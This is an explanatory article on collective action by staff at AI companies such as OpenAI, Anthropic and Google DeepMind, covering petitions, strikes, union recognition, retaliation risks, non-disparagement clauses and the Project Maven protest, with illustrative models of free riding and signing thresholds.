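# Collective action by employees at AI companies: leverage, retaliation and the conditions for organising

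## AI company staff and the forms their protest takes

Employees of companies that develop artificial intelligence sometimes act together to change what their employer builds, whom it sells to or how it treats its staff. This collective action ranges from signing a petition to forming a union with a legal right to bargain. The employers that come up most often are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, which has a large office in London. In 2026, the disputes at these companies that drew the most attention were about military customers and safety rather than pay.

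Most organisers use "tech worker" to mean anyone whom a technology company employs or contracts, as well as anyone who does technical work elsewhere, such as a programmer at a newspaper. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarly broad definition for its interviews with 44 American organisers at 28 workplaces. Meredith Whittaker, who helped lead protests at Google before she left the company, told Jaffe for *Organizing Big Tech* (2021) that she wants a definition to match the alliances workers would need to take on companies of this size. However, such a broad term covers people with very different bargaining positions.

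### Who works at an AI company

The researchers and senior engineers who design and train the models are the highest-paid staff. There are few of them, and companies compete hard to hire them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that this competition pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Much of that pay typically comes as shares that vest, meaning that they pass to the employee in instalments over several years. While they stay, researchers have a personal stake in the company's valuation, and they forfeit any unvested shares if they leave early.

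Most salaried staff are well below that level. They include ordinary software engineers, product managers, technical writers, recruiters and customer support workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) reports that full-time US workers in computing and mathematical jobs earned a median of $2,015 a week in 2025, compared with $1,204 for all full-time workers. That is good pay, but an employer can replace most of these people far more easily than a leading researcher. Pay also varies by job title, and one customer support worker told Sum and colleagues that many people in support, contracting and logistics made about $30,000 a year.

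The people who prepare the material that models learn from are usually employed by other companies. Some label data, for instance by marking what an image contains. Others rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust it. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. The sample was small and a union helped collect the data, so the figures may not represent data workers as a whole. But a contractor who worked in an office gave Sum and colleagues a similar account, having earned a third of what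 the person across the desk made for the same work on the same project.

Much of the labelling happens abroad. OpenAI and Google rely on workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines. Those in Kenya have founded a Data Labelers Association, whose campaign Koebler describes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026). Many of the guards, cafeteria staff and shuttle drivers at technology companies' offices also work for outside firms. Organising is difficult for all these workers because the company whose decisions they want to change is not formally their employer.

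### From a petition to a union

What staff can win depends heavily on their leverage, meaning the harm they can credibly threaten to do to an employer that ignores them. The usual forms of action, from least to most leverage, are the petition, the open letter, the refusal of a task, the walkout, the threat of mass resignation, the strike and the recognised union.

A petition is a request to management signed by many employees. Everyone keeps working, so the employer loses almost nothing by refusing. Organisers value petitions mainly as a "structure test", a trial that shows how many colleagues will take a small action openly. An open letter makes the same sort of request in public, which adds embarrassment or political pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged the US government to support international work on tools for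 deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers made no demand on any employer, and they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. When senior staff are happy to sign a letter, organisers learn little from it about how many colleagues would defy those staff.

Refusing a task burdens the employer more, because somebody else has to do the work or it stays undone. After the 2016 US election, programmers signed the Never Again pledge, promising not to let their employers use their work for surveillance, deportation or imprisonment. Such a pledge commits people in advance, and its effect depends on whether enough people with the relevant skills keep it when they are assigned such work.

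In a walkout, staff leave their desks together, normally for a few hours and with an announced end. Google employees did this in 50 cities on 1 November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual misconduct claims. The employer directly loses only part of a day's work, but also faces press coverage. A threat of mass resignation exposes the employer to a far greater loss, while the signers lose little if the employer gives way. OpenAI's staff made the best-known such threat in November 2023, when most of them signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The protest was unusual because staff were supporting their chief executive. He returned within days.

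Strikers go without wages until the employer concedes or they give up. Around AI, the workers who have turned to strikes are the lower-paid ones. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that content moderators in Spain, who screen what people post online, have held their first strikes. In September 2026, about 14,000 guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies authorised a strike, which allows union leaders to call one but does not begin it (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). The guards, who are employed by staffing agencies, alleged an unfair labour practice, the American term for a breach of labour law by an employer or a union.

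A recognised union constrains an employer for longer than any other form of staff protest. Under recognition, the employer accepts, by choice or under a legal order, that the union bargains for a defined group of staff. Management then has to negotiate a contract, whose terms stay in force after petitions have ended.

Workers join a minority union individually and pay dues, but the union lacks the majority or the recognition needed to bargain a contract. The Alphabet Workers Union chose this form. Jaffe reports that it went public in January 2021 with just over 200 members and had around 900 by that spring, still a small fraction of the company's staff. But when Shannon Wait, a subcontracted worker at a Google data centre in South Carolina, was suspended after asking about hazard pay, the union got her reinstated by filing a charge with the US labour regulator.

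The ranking is only a rule of thumb, because how much pressure an act puts on an employer depends on who takes part. A staffing agency can replace guards, but nobody can quickly replace researchers who know how a particular company trains its largest model. A letter from a few dozen of these researchers may therefore worry management more than a strike by thousands of other workers.

### How a union wins recognition

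In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, holds an election among the staff of a bargaining unit, the group of jobs that the union wants to represent. If the union wins a majority of the votes cast, it becomes the staff's exclusive bargaining agent, and an employer that then refuses to bargain with it commits an unfair labour practice, according to the NLRB's *Conduct Elections*. An employer can also recognise a union voluntarily, without an election.

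In Britain, a union seeking recognition first tries to reach a voluntary agreement with the employer. Most recognition has come about this way, according to A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar*. If the two sides can't agree, the law firm Osborne Clarke explains, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, as long as at least 10% of workers in the proposed unit are members. Since 6 April 2026, a union has needed only a simple majority of the votes cast to win a ballot. It no longer also needs support from 40% of the unit, according to a government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*.

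Few American software workers belong to a union. In 2025, the membership rate was 3.7% in computer and mathematical occupations (239,000 of 6.5 million people), compared with 10.0% for all wage and salary workers and 5.9% in the private sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The computing rate was also 3.7% in 2024, so the recent disputes had not yet produced a visible rise in membership. The 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. The computing category includes programmers at banks, hospitals and public agencies, and there is no separate figure for AI companies.

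In the same data, union members had higher median weekly earnings than non-union workers among all full-time workers ($1,404 against $1,174), but lower median earnings in computing jobs ($1,665 against $2,045). These are raw medians, and some of the gap may reflect which employers have unions. Taken at face value, though, they give engineers no obvious financial reason to join a union.

### Organising since the 1960s

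Political protest among American technology workers goes back to the 1960s and 1970s. Members of Computer People for Peace demonstrated against the Vietnam War at conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. The IBM Black Workers Alliance and the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement campaigned for racial justice and against apartheid in South Africa. Sum and colleagues note that no US tech union succeeded in that period, although mass strikes in France and Italy led to sector-wide bargaining there. In the 1990s, people with insecure jobs led the organising. Contractors at Microsoft, who lacked the benefits and stock options of some of their co-workers, formed the Washington Alliance of Technology Workers, and several hundred IBM workers formed Alliance@IBM. The Californian broadcaster KQED recounts that both groups fell far short of the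 numbers they needed for recognition. Guards, shuttle drivers and cafeteria staff in Silicon Valley began organising in the same decade, with help from established service unions.

Salaried engineers joined the organising after Donald Trump's election in 2016, when many of them started to worry about what governments might do with their work. Within two years Google staff had pressed the company into giving up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and had staged their walkout. Workers at HCL America, a Google subcontractor, formed the first officially recognised US tech union in 2019, and staff at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter followed. The layoffs that spread through the industry from 2022 led some of the organisers whom Sum and colleagues interviewed to turn to a union for protection and better severance terms, while others found their coworkers too frightened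 of further layoffs to take part.

Military uses of AI then set salaried staff against their employers again. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, says in KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) that he had kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza began in 2023. Google's part in the war led him to the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist network. Sum and colleagues heard similar motives from many of their interviewees, including a data worker who feared that their labels had helped to train weapons. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon during 2026. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the division's London staff were heading for a union vote that year, driven in large part by the Israeli military's use of its technology. Safety also caused conflict. OpenAI dismissed three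 employees in October 2026 who say that the company punished them for being outspoken about it. The company says that they mishandled sensitive information, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Four views on what staff should do

People who have watched or taken part in these disputes disagree about what staff should do next, and their positions fall roughly into four.

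1. Scarce skills are enough, because a company that cannot replace its researchers has to listen to them whether or not they have a union.
2. Only a recognised union can bind a company, since management can drop a concession once the pressure is off but has to honour a contract.
3. Open disputes at work must come before a union, because staff learn to rely on one another by fighting over a shared grievance, and a union founded without that experience has members on paper who may not act.
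4. Staff should not decide company policy at all, and the choice of what to build and whom to supply belongs to managers who answer for the business and to governments that answer to voters.

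## What an employee risks by taking part

A campaign needs people to join it, but each of them often has more to lose than to gain by joining. If Google gives up a military contract after a protest, every employee who objected to the contract gets what they wanted, including those who kept quiet, but only those who protested took a risk. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which people who share an aim may fail to pursue it because each of them does better by leaving the effort to others.

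### Free riding and the decision to sign

The economist Mancur Olson set out the standard account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people in a large group mostly won't organise to pursue a common interest, as many political scientists of the time assumed they would, because one person's contribution barely changes the result and nobody can keep the benefit from free riders, the people who contribute nothing. A small group can manage better, since one member may gain enough to justify acting alone. Olson thought a large group needs either compulsion or "selective incentives", meaning benefits that only contributors receive, such as a union's insurance or legal help.

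Trade unions were one of Olson's main cases. He observed that over 90% of American union members stayed away from meetings, yet over 90% of workers would vote to make membership and dues compulsory. He saw no contradiction in this, because a worker can want a strong union and still prefer that someone else attend the meetings.

Olson's free rider saves only money and time. An employee who protests against an employer's decision may also lose a job, so the calculation needs a term for punishment. It can take the form of an inequality, similar to the one that the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook used in 1968 to explain why people vote. A person joins if:

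**Δp × V + D > q × C**

Δp is how much the employee's participation raises the chance of success, and V is how much they value success. D is how much they value acting on principle, whatever the outcome. The risk depends on q, the chance of punishment, and C, how much the punishment would harm them.

In this example, where all the figures are made up, some of a company's 3,000 employees petition it to drop a contract. A typical objector values success at $20,000 and acting on principle at $500. Each signature raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. The company will dismiss one signer at random, which would cost that person $200,000. The table compares the 20th person to sign with the 1,000th.

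| | 20th signer | 1,000th signer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a better chance of success (Δp × V) | $2 | $2 |
| Worth of acting on principle (D) | $500 | $500 |
| Chance of dismissal (q) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected cost of dismissal (q × C) | $10,000 | $200 |
| Decision | Refuses | Signs |

Both people care equally about the contract, but the 1,000th signs because so many others share the risk. With these figures, an objector becomes willing to sign at about the 400th signature. If the company were prepared to dismiss ten signers instead of one, that point would move to nearly the 4,000th signature, which is more people than the company employs. Without the $500 for principle, nobody would sign, which is Olson's result with a penalty added. Even the 3,000th signer would take on a risk worth $67 for a gain of $2.

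Employers tend to look for whoever started the petition rather than pick signers at random, so the first few signers face a higher risk than the table shows.

The formula's weakness is that it depends heavily on D. If somebody signs against their own interests, one can always say that they must have cared a lot about acting on principle, and no evidence could disprove it. The formula is more useful for comparing situations in which the risks differ. It also leaves out social pressure, which can make it uncomfortable to refuse once most of a team has signed. Low risk and social pressure both help explain why nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023. Their letter said that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, so C was small, and it may have been more awkward to refuse when most colleagues were signing.

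### How one reluctant person can stop a campaign

People also watch one another before deciding whether to join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. The objector in the invented company has a threshold of about 400.

Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but the arithmetic is the same for 100 colleagues deciding whether to sign a petition. Suppose their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 signs unprompted. That signature is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, those two signatures are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

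Suppose a second office is the same except that the colleague with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2. The first person still signs, but nobody else will sign after seeing only one signature, so the petition stops at one name. An outsider would probably describe the first office as united in anger and the second as content apart from one eccentric, although 99 of the 100 people are identical. The number of signatures on a petition is therefore poor evidence of what a workforce thinks, and a manager who takes a short list as a sign of satisfaction may be badly wrong.

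The example also suggests that early signers matter more than the table implied. If the 20th signature leads a hundred other people to sign, it raises the chance of success by far more than 0.01 percentage points. On the invented figures, though, it would have to raise that chance by 47.5 points before the 20th signer could expect a net gain. Early signers are mostly people with an unusually strong sense of principle or unusually little to lose.

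Organisers can get around the gap by collecting conditional promises to sign, then publishing the names together once there are enough to satisfy everyone's condition. This could work in the second office, where all 100 people would sign if each knew that the other 99 would. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (Kapoor, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found tech workers doing something similar. Some organisers said that many colleagues would go public only after support had reached a certain percentage, which varied with how much each person had at risk. The method depends on keeping the list from management until the names are published. In several of the campaigns in the study, somebody leaked the whole effort before its launch.

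### What there is to lose

Unvested shares are often the largest part of C for senior researchers. Suppose that an engineer receives shares worth $800,000 (another invented figure) that vest evenly over four years. Dismissal after the first year costs the engineer $600,000, or $1.2 million if the share price has doubled since the grant. The penalty therefore grows fastest at companies whose share price is rising fastest. Owning shares can also reduce V, because a protest that loses the employer a large customer may lower the value of the protester's own shares.

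Vested shares can also deter people from taking part. Google's shares trade on a stock exchange, so its employees can generally sell them once they vest. At an unlisted company, staff usually have to wait for a sale that the company arranges, and the company may decide who can sell. Former employees with valuable shares can therefore still depend on the company to let them sell.

A rival that badly wants a researcher may compensate them for what they forfeit by leaving, so they may have little to fear from dismissal. But their contract can delay the move. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), Google DeepMind's non-compete clauses kept some leavers out of the industry for up to a year. Google defended the clauses as standard. In a field that changes this quickly, losing expertise during a year away may hurt a researcher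 more than losing salary.

Other staff have less money at stake but fewer alternatives to their current job. Many engineers in the United States hold an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that depends on the employer's sponsorship. Sum and colleagues note that this limits their freedom to change jobs or speak out about working conditions. A holder who loses the job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch to a different immigration status or leave the country. Dismissal can therefore force a whole family to move.

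Taking part may also hurt an employee's references. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, and staff move between them, so a manager who thinks of someone as a troublemaker may well know the people who are hiring elsewhere. The effect on hiring is hard to measure because rejected applicants rarely learn what anyone said about them.

### What organisers say happened to them

Kapoor and colleagues give the most detailed account of these risks. Between October and December 2021, they interviewed 29 people who had organised colleagues at 17 American workplaces without a union. Each interview lasted 90 to 120 minutes. Nineteen had worked on campaigns for a recognised union and ten on other actions. Twenty-four were full-time employees, three found work through gig platforms and two were contractors. To protect the interviewees, the researchers did not record the interviews; one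 asked the questions while another typed.

In nearly all the interviews, organisers said that management had retaliated against them or their fellow organisers, in campaigns that won as well as those that lost. Some companies dismissed people, and others used quieter methods. A few interviewees described organisers who got bad performance reviews although their work had not changed. One said that a fellow organiser's projects, which had earlier been praised, were suddenly cancelled after the campaign went public. Counts of dismissals don't include such harm, and it is hard for the victim to prove.

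Employees also faced risks from colleagues, some of whom reported the organising to their supervisors. Interviewees worried about how their peers saw them, and one knew of a private chat channel in which co-workers complained about them. Fear of being known as the office activist kept some people cautious even when they did not expect to lose their jobs.

Almost every organiser described burnout, in themselves or in others. They organised on top of a full-time job, and much of the work was calming arguments and listening to upset colleagues. Many had expected the campaign to be hard, but not so tiring. Unlike the other risks, burnout is close to certain, whether or not the company ever finds out about the organising. It also falls on the few people who organise, since signing a petition takes only a minute.

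The study can't supply a figure for q because the researchers deliberately did not count how often each kind of harm occurred. They found interviewees through their own contacts, social media and recommendations, and the group was young and highly educated. They also spoke only to organisers, who are the most likely targets, so the results probably exaggerate the danger to an ordinary signer. But the sample left out people who were too afraid to organise. It also included few contractors, who have less legal protection and may also have been too afraid to organise.

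Several interviewees agreed that employees are safer acting together, as the invented petition suggests. One organiser said that retaliation was very low "if we move together". In another campaign, the organisers promised to take action, up to stopping work, if the company punished one of them. A promise like that affects the employer's decision as well as the signer's, because dismissing one person could lead many others to stop work.

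### Leaving instead of speaking

An unhappy employee can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving with trying to change things from within in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called the first "exit", as when a worker resigns or a customer changes brand, and the second "voice". Hirschman thought that a credible threat of exit gives voice much of its force. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. One of his cases was Nigeria's state railway, where the customers hurt most by poor service switched to lorries, so management lost the people who would have complained loudest. Loyalty can help by making such people stay longer.

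In 2026, two researchers at Google DeepMind raised objections internally and then left. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, one of them recounts drafting a proposal to limit military use of the company's models and sending it to the division's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. The researcher left after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that lacked those limits.

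The other was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori learned more about Project Nimbus while on maternity leave. Under this $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. Google says the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Liguori came to regard her employer as complicit in genocide and her own project as "the nice face of the devil".

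When Liguori returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act. She also asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and she says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the Pentagon deal. Google signed it in late April 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

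Liguori told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to do her daily work. The formula leaves out this kind of loss, because it assumes that an employee loses nothing by keeping quiet. For someone in that position, salary and shares are a weaker reason to stay.

Her departure partly bears out Hirschman's worry. She had been involved in the union drive at DeepMind, which lost a committed supporter when she left. Leaving also let her speak to the press without fear of dismissal, which she did. Exit normally helps voice in this way, but some AI companies have used contracts to stop former employees from speaking out.

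### Contracts that outlast the job

A non-disparagement clause forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company. It goes further than a duty of confidentiality because it can cover opinions and publicly known facts. It keeps q and C in the formula above zero after the person has left.

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned and which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

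The secrecy was probably as effective as the money. Since nobody who had signed could mention the agreement, staff had no easy way to learn its terms before they resigned, and those who objected could not find one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance, was one of the few to refuse. He said the equity he expected to give up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Leaked company documents, which Piper reported on later that month, also gave OpenAI wide power to stop former staff from selling their equity, so even those who kept it could be unable to sell.

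OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless the obligation was mutual. In June 2024 it also said that current and former employees could sell shares on equal terms. Staff won these changes without a strike or a union, mainly because the terms looked indefensible once they were public.

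A company can also enforce such a clause. Meta obtained an order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who had published a critical memoir. Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer* reports a statement in the British Parliament that she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta replied that she had accepted the agreement voluntarily when she left.

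At Google DeepMind, staff accepted the ban on criticising the company when they were hired, and the threat of a lawsuit enforced it. Liguori's contract made the ban last for life. In October 2026 she broke it by speaking to the BBC and other outlets about Google's military work and sharing the contract's terms. She told Breese that she had always been ready for dismissal, but that "being sued by Google is different". An engineer who is dismissed loses a job and some shares, but a lawsuit from one of the richest companies in the world can take their savings. Liguori still thought the risk was worth taking. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she argues that employees can do more than they think and encourages others to speak out.

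Her colleagues in Britain began checking their own contracts. The Washington Post reviewed one of these contracts and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Dozens of staff discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers.

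In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google also removed the ban on post-employment criticism from contracts for new staff. But existing contracts did not change, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and employees kept asking Google to remove the wording.

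They had good reason to want more than an assurance. An executive's promise lowers the chance of a lawsuit, but a later executive might withdraw it, and the possible loss is so large that even a small chance matters. To use invented numbers again, a 1% chance of a $1 million lawsuit is an expected loss of $10,000, the same as the one that kept the 20th signer from joining the petition. Deleting the clause would remove that risk. One employee told the Post that if Google could not enforce the wording anyway, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". A clause can intimidate people without any lawsuit if those who signed it are unsure what would happen if they spoke.

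Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked into other leading AI companies and found none with a clause as restrictive, although OpenAI's had been at least as harsh until 2024. Steinhorn reports that by 1 December 2026 Google was looking to amend the old contracts as well.

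## The view that scarce skills give staff a say without a union

Employees who are hard to replace have less reason to fear dismissal. Some observers conclude that AI researchers can manage without a union, because a company that needs them this badly will listen to a petition or a refusal. In 2019, Demis Hassabis told an interviewer that there weren't enough AI researchers to go around, so "researchers individually have a lot of power", and he advised them not to work with companies whose results they disagreed with.

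### Why scarcity might be enough

Belfield (2020) opens *Activism by the AI Community* with that remark and sets out the case in detail. The paper reviews protests by AI researchers and engineers between 2013 and 2019. To explain why several worked, it uses a definition of bargaining power from labour economics: a side is strong if it can harm the other side when they fail to agree, and can avoid or withstand the harm to itself.

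By that definition, AI staff looked strong. Online services need constant upkeep and can't be stockpiled, so a dispute with the people who maintain them soon hurts the company. Consumer companies such as Google also have more to fear from bad publicity than Palantir, a data-analysis firm that sells mainly to large clients. Replacements were hard to find, and a skeleton crew could not keep a research lab going. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares, a sign that demand exceeded supply. The size of the shortage was unclear because estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from 22,400 to 300,000.

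Staff also have to agree, and Belfield thought they mostly did. They attended the same conferences, published on the same free websites and held similar ideas about responsible research, which helped them act together across employers. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

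Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, suggest that management cares about open letters, even though everyone who signs keeps working, because it fears losing recruits. Nothing breaks on the day software engineers stop adding features, but a company that engineers come to dislike will lose recruits to its rivals. Boag and colleagues think this fear helped some early open letters succeed. They also point out that a few workers can matter more than thousands of others. At one American pork factory, the people who unloaded the hogs could halt the whole production line by themselves. Boag and colleagues expect some specialised teams at technology companies to be in a similar position.

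However, Boag and colleagues do not think scarce skills are enough. They consider a strike by most of the workforce the best source of leverage, and they criticise Belfield for relying on a handful of famous cases.

Both papers describe the job market of their time. Belfield wrote during a hiring boom, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and warned that universities were training many more specialists, who might not share the older researchers' outlook. Boag and colleagues studied protests only up to 2021, before the industry's wave of layoffs.

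### Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the best-known success for this kind of protest. The US Defense Department had started the project in April 2017 to make software to detect objects in drone footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, wanted Google above all. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, told Hendrix for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Cukor approached DeepMind first and never got a reply. He ended up with Google's cloud division, which was looking for customers.

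Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 through an intermediary called ECS Federal. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, later told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. According to emails reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's share was $15 million, and a member of its defence sales team expected spending on the programme to grow to $250 million a year. The same employee linked the project to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, under which a single company would supply the Pentagon with up to $10 billion of cloud computing over ten years.

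Most staff outside the cloud division knew nothing about Maven until February 2018. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an article that the AI Now Institute excerpts, and reporters revealed the contract in March. Employees then petitioned Sundar Pichai to cancel it and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", The Washington Times (2018) reported.

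Accounts of the petition give different totals because people kept signing. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April, including those of dozens of senior engineers. By the start of June there were more than 4,000, or about 5% of full-time staff. Google replied that most people had signed before it could explain the contract and described the work as "non-offensive", according to *'The business of war'* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

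Nine respected engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everybody else's and that military agencies often want for secret data. Bloomberg News reported this in *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), citing four current and former employees. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature after hearing the engineers' objections. Another said only that the engineers got it scaled down. Colleagues admired the engineers and called them the "Group of Nine".

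Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen employees had resigned over Maven by mid-May. On 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018).

A week later the company published its AI Principles. In them, Google ruled out four kinds of AI:

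- technology likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was less than the petition had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. The clause on weapons might not even have covered Maven, since the main purpose of software that labels drone footage is arguably to find people rather than injure them.

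### What changed Google's mind

Google never said which part of the protest had persuaded it, but its executives had worried about publicity from the start. In September 2017, before staff had heard of the contract, Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's head scientist, warned colleagues by email that news of it would be "red meat to the media". The petition and the leaks later caused the publicity she had feared. When Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract, she said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018).

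The Group of Nine threatened a bigger loss. Bloomberg News' sources called their refusal a catalyst for the wider protests, although Boag and colleagues place the refusal after a company meeting in April, when thousands had already signed the petition. The air gap mattered more for JEDI than for Maven. Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October 2018, saying that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked the certifications for parts of the contract. The nine engineers may therefore have had more influence on Google's withdrawal from JEDI than on its decision to give up Maven.

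But Google could easily have given the job to other engineers, because the feature was not very difficult to build. Overruling nine people whom the rest of the staff admired would have been harder. Their leverage came more from their standing among colleagues than from rare skills, which fits Belfield's point about a shared culture better than the one about scarcity.

The resignations can't have hurt Google much directly, since only a dozen of its roughly 80,000 full-time staff left, but they may have worried managers that more would follow. Fortune reported that 74% of respondents to the company's 2018 staff survey had confidence in Pichai and his team, down 18 percentage points from the year before. That fall can't be attributed to Maven alone, because staff also protested that year about sexual misconduct and a censored search engine for China.

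It also helped that Google lost little money by giving up the contract. It served out the full term, and $15 million was a trivial sum for a company whose parent took in more than $100 billion in 2017. The labour organiser Jane McAlevey, on whose work Boag and colleagues draw, argues that workers need more power to win demands that cost the employer more. The possible future contracts were worth far more than Maven, but Google did not rule them out, and it kept bidding for JEDI for another four months.

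Surprise probably played a part too, and an employer is unlikely to be surprised in the same way twice. Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2021 that the protesters had caught Google's leaders unprepared, although the company had more military veterans and veterans' relatives than protesters. Fortune (2021) reported his remarks as Google was seeking a share of JEDI's successor. Brown wanted technology companies to work with the military, so he had a motive to play down the protest. But Tyler Breisacher, a developer who resigned over Maven, also thought that managers had not expected the contract to be so controversial.

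The protest had much less effect on Project Maven itself. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the military used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Google told staff that the company replacing it would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service, The Intercept (2019) reported. Cukor turned to Palantir for the display that Google was supposed to build, and Palantir's version is now used across the US armed forces.

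Google's employees could withhold only their own labour, and the Pentagon found other companies whose staff were willing. This shows a weakness in one of Belfield's arguments, which treats AI staff as "veto players", people who must agree before a change can happen. Belfield argues that military AI needs the consent of the government, company managers and the staff who would build it. But to veto the technology, researchers at all the capable companies would have had to refuse.

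Even at Google, employees' veto over military work was temporary. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and that a letter from hundreds of employees did not stop its Pentagon deal in 2026.

### The Muslim registry and police face recognition

Boag and colleagues count two campaigns across several companies as successes alongside Maven. The first began after Donald Trump said during his 2016 campaign that he would set up a database of Muslims in the United States. More than 50 IBM engineers asked their employer to let staff refuse work on government contracts that violated civil liberties, and 2,843 tech workers signed the Never Again pledge that December. Twitter had been the only large technology company to oppose a registry publicly, but Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft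 and others then made similar commitments. The Trump administration did not pursue the registry.

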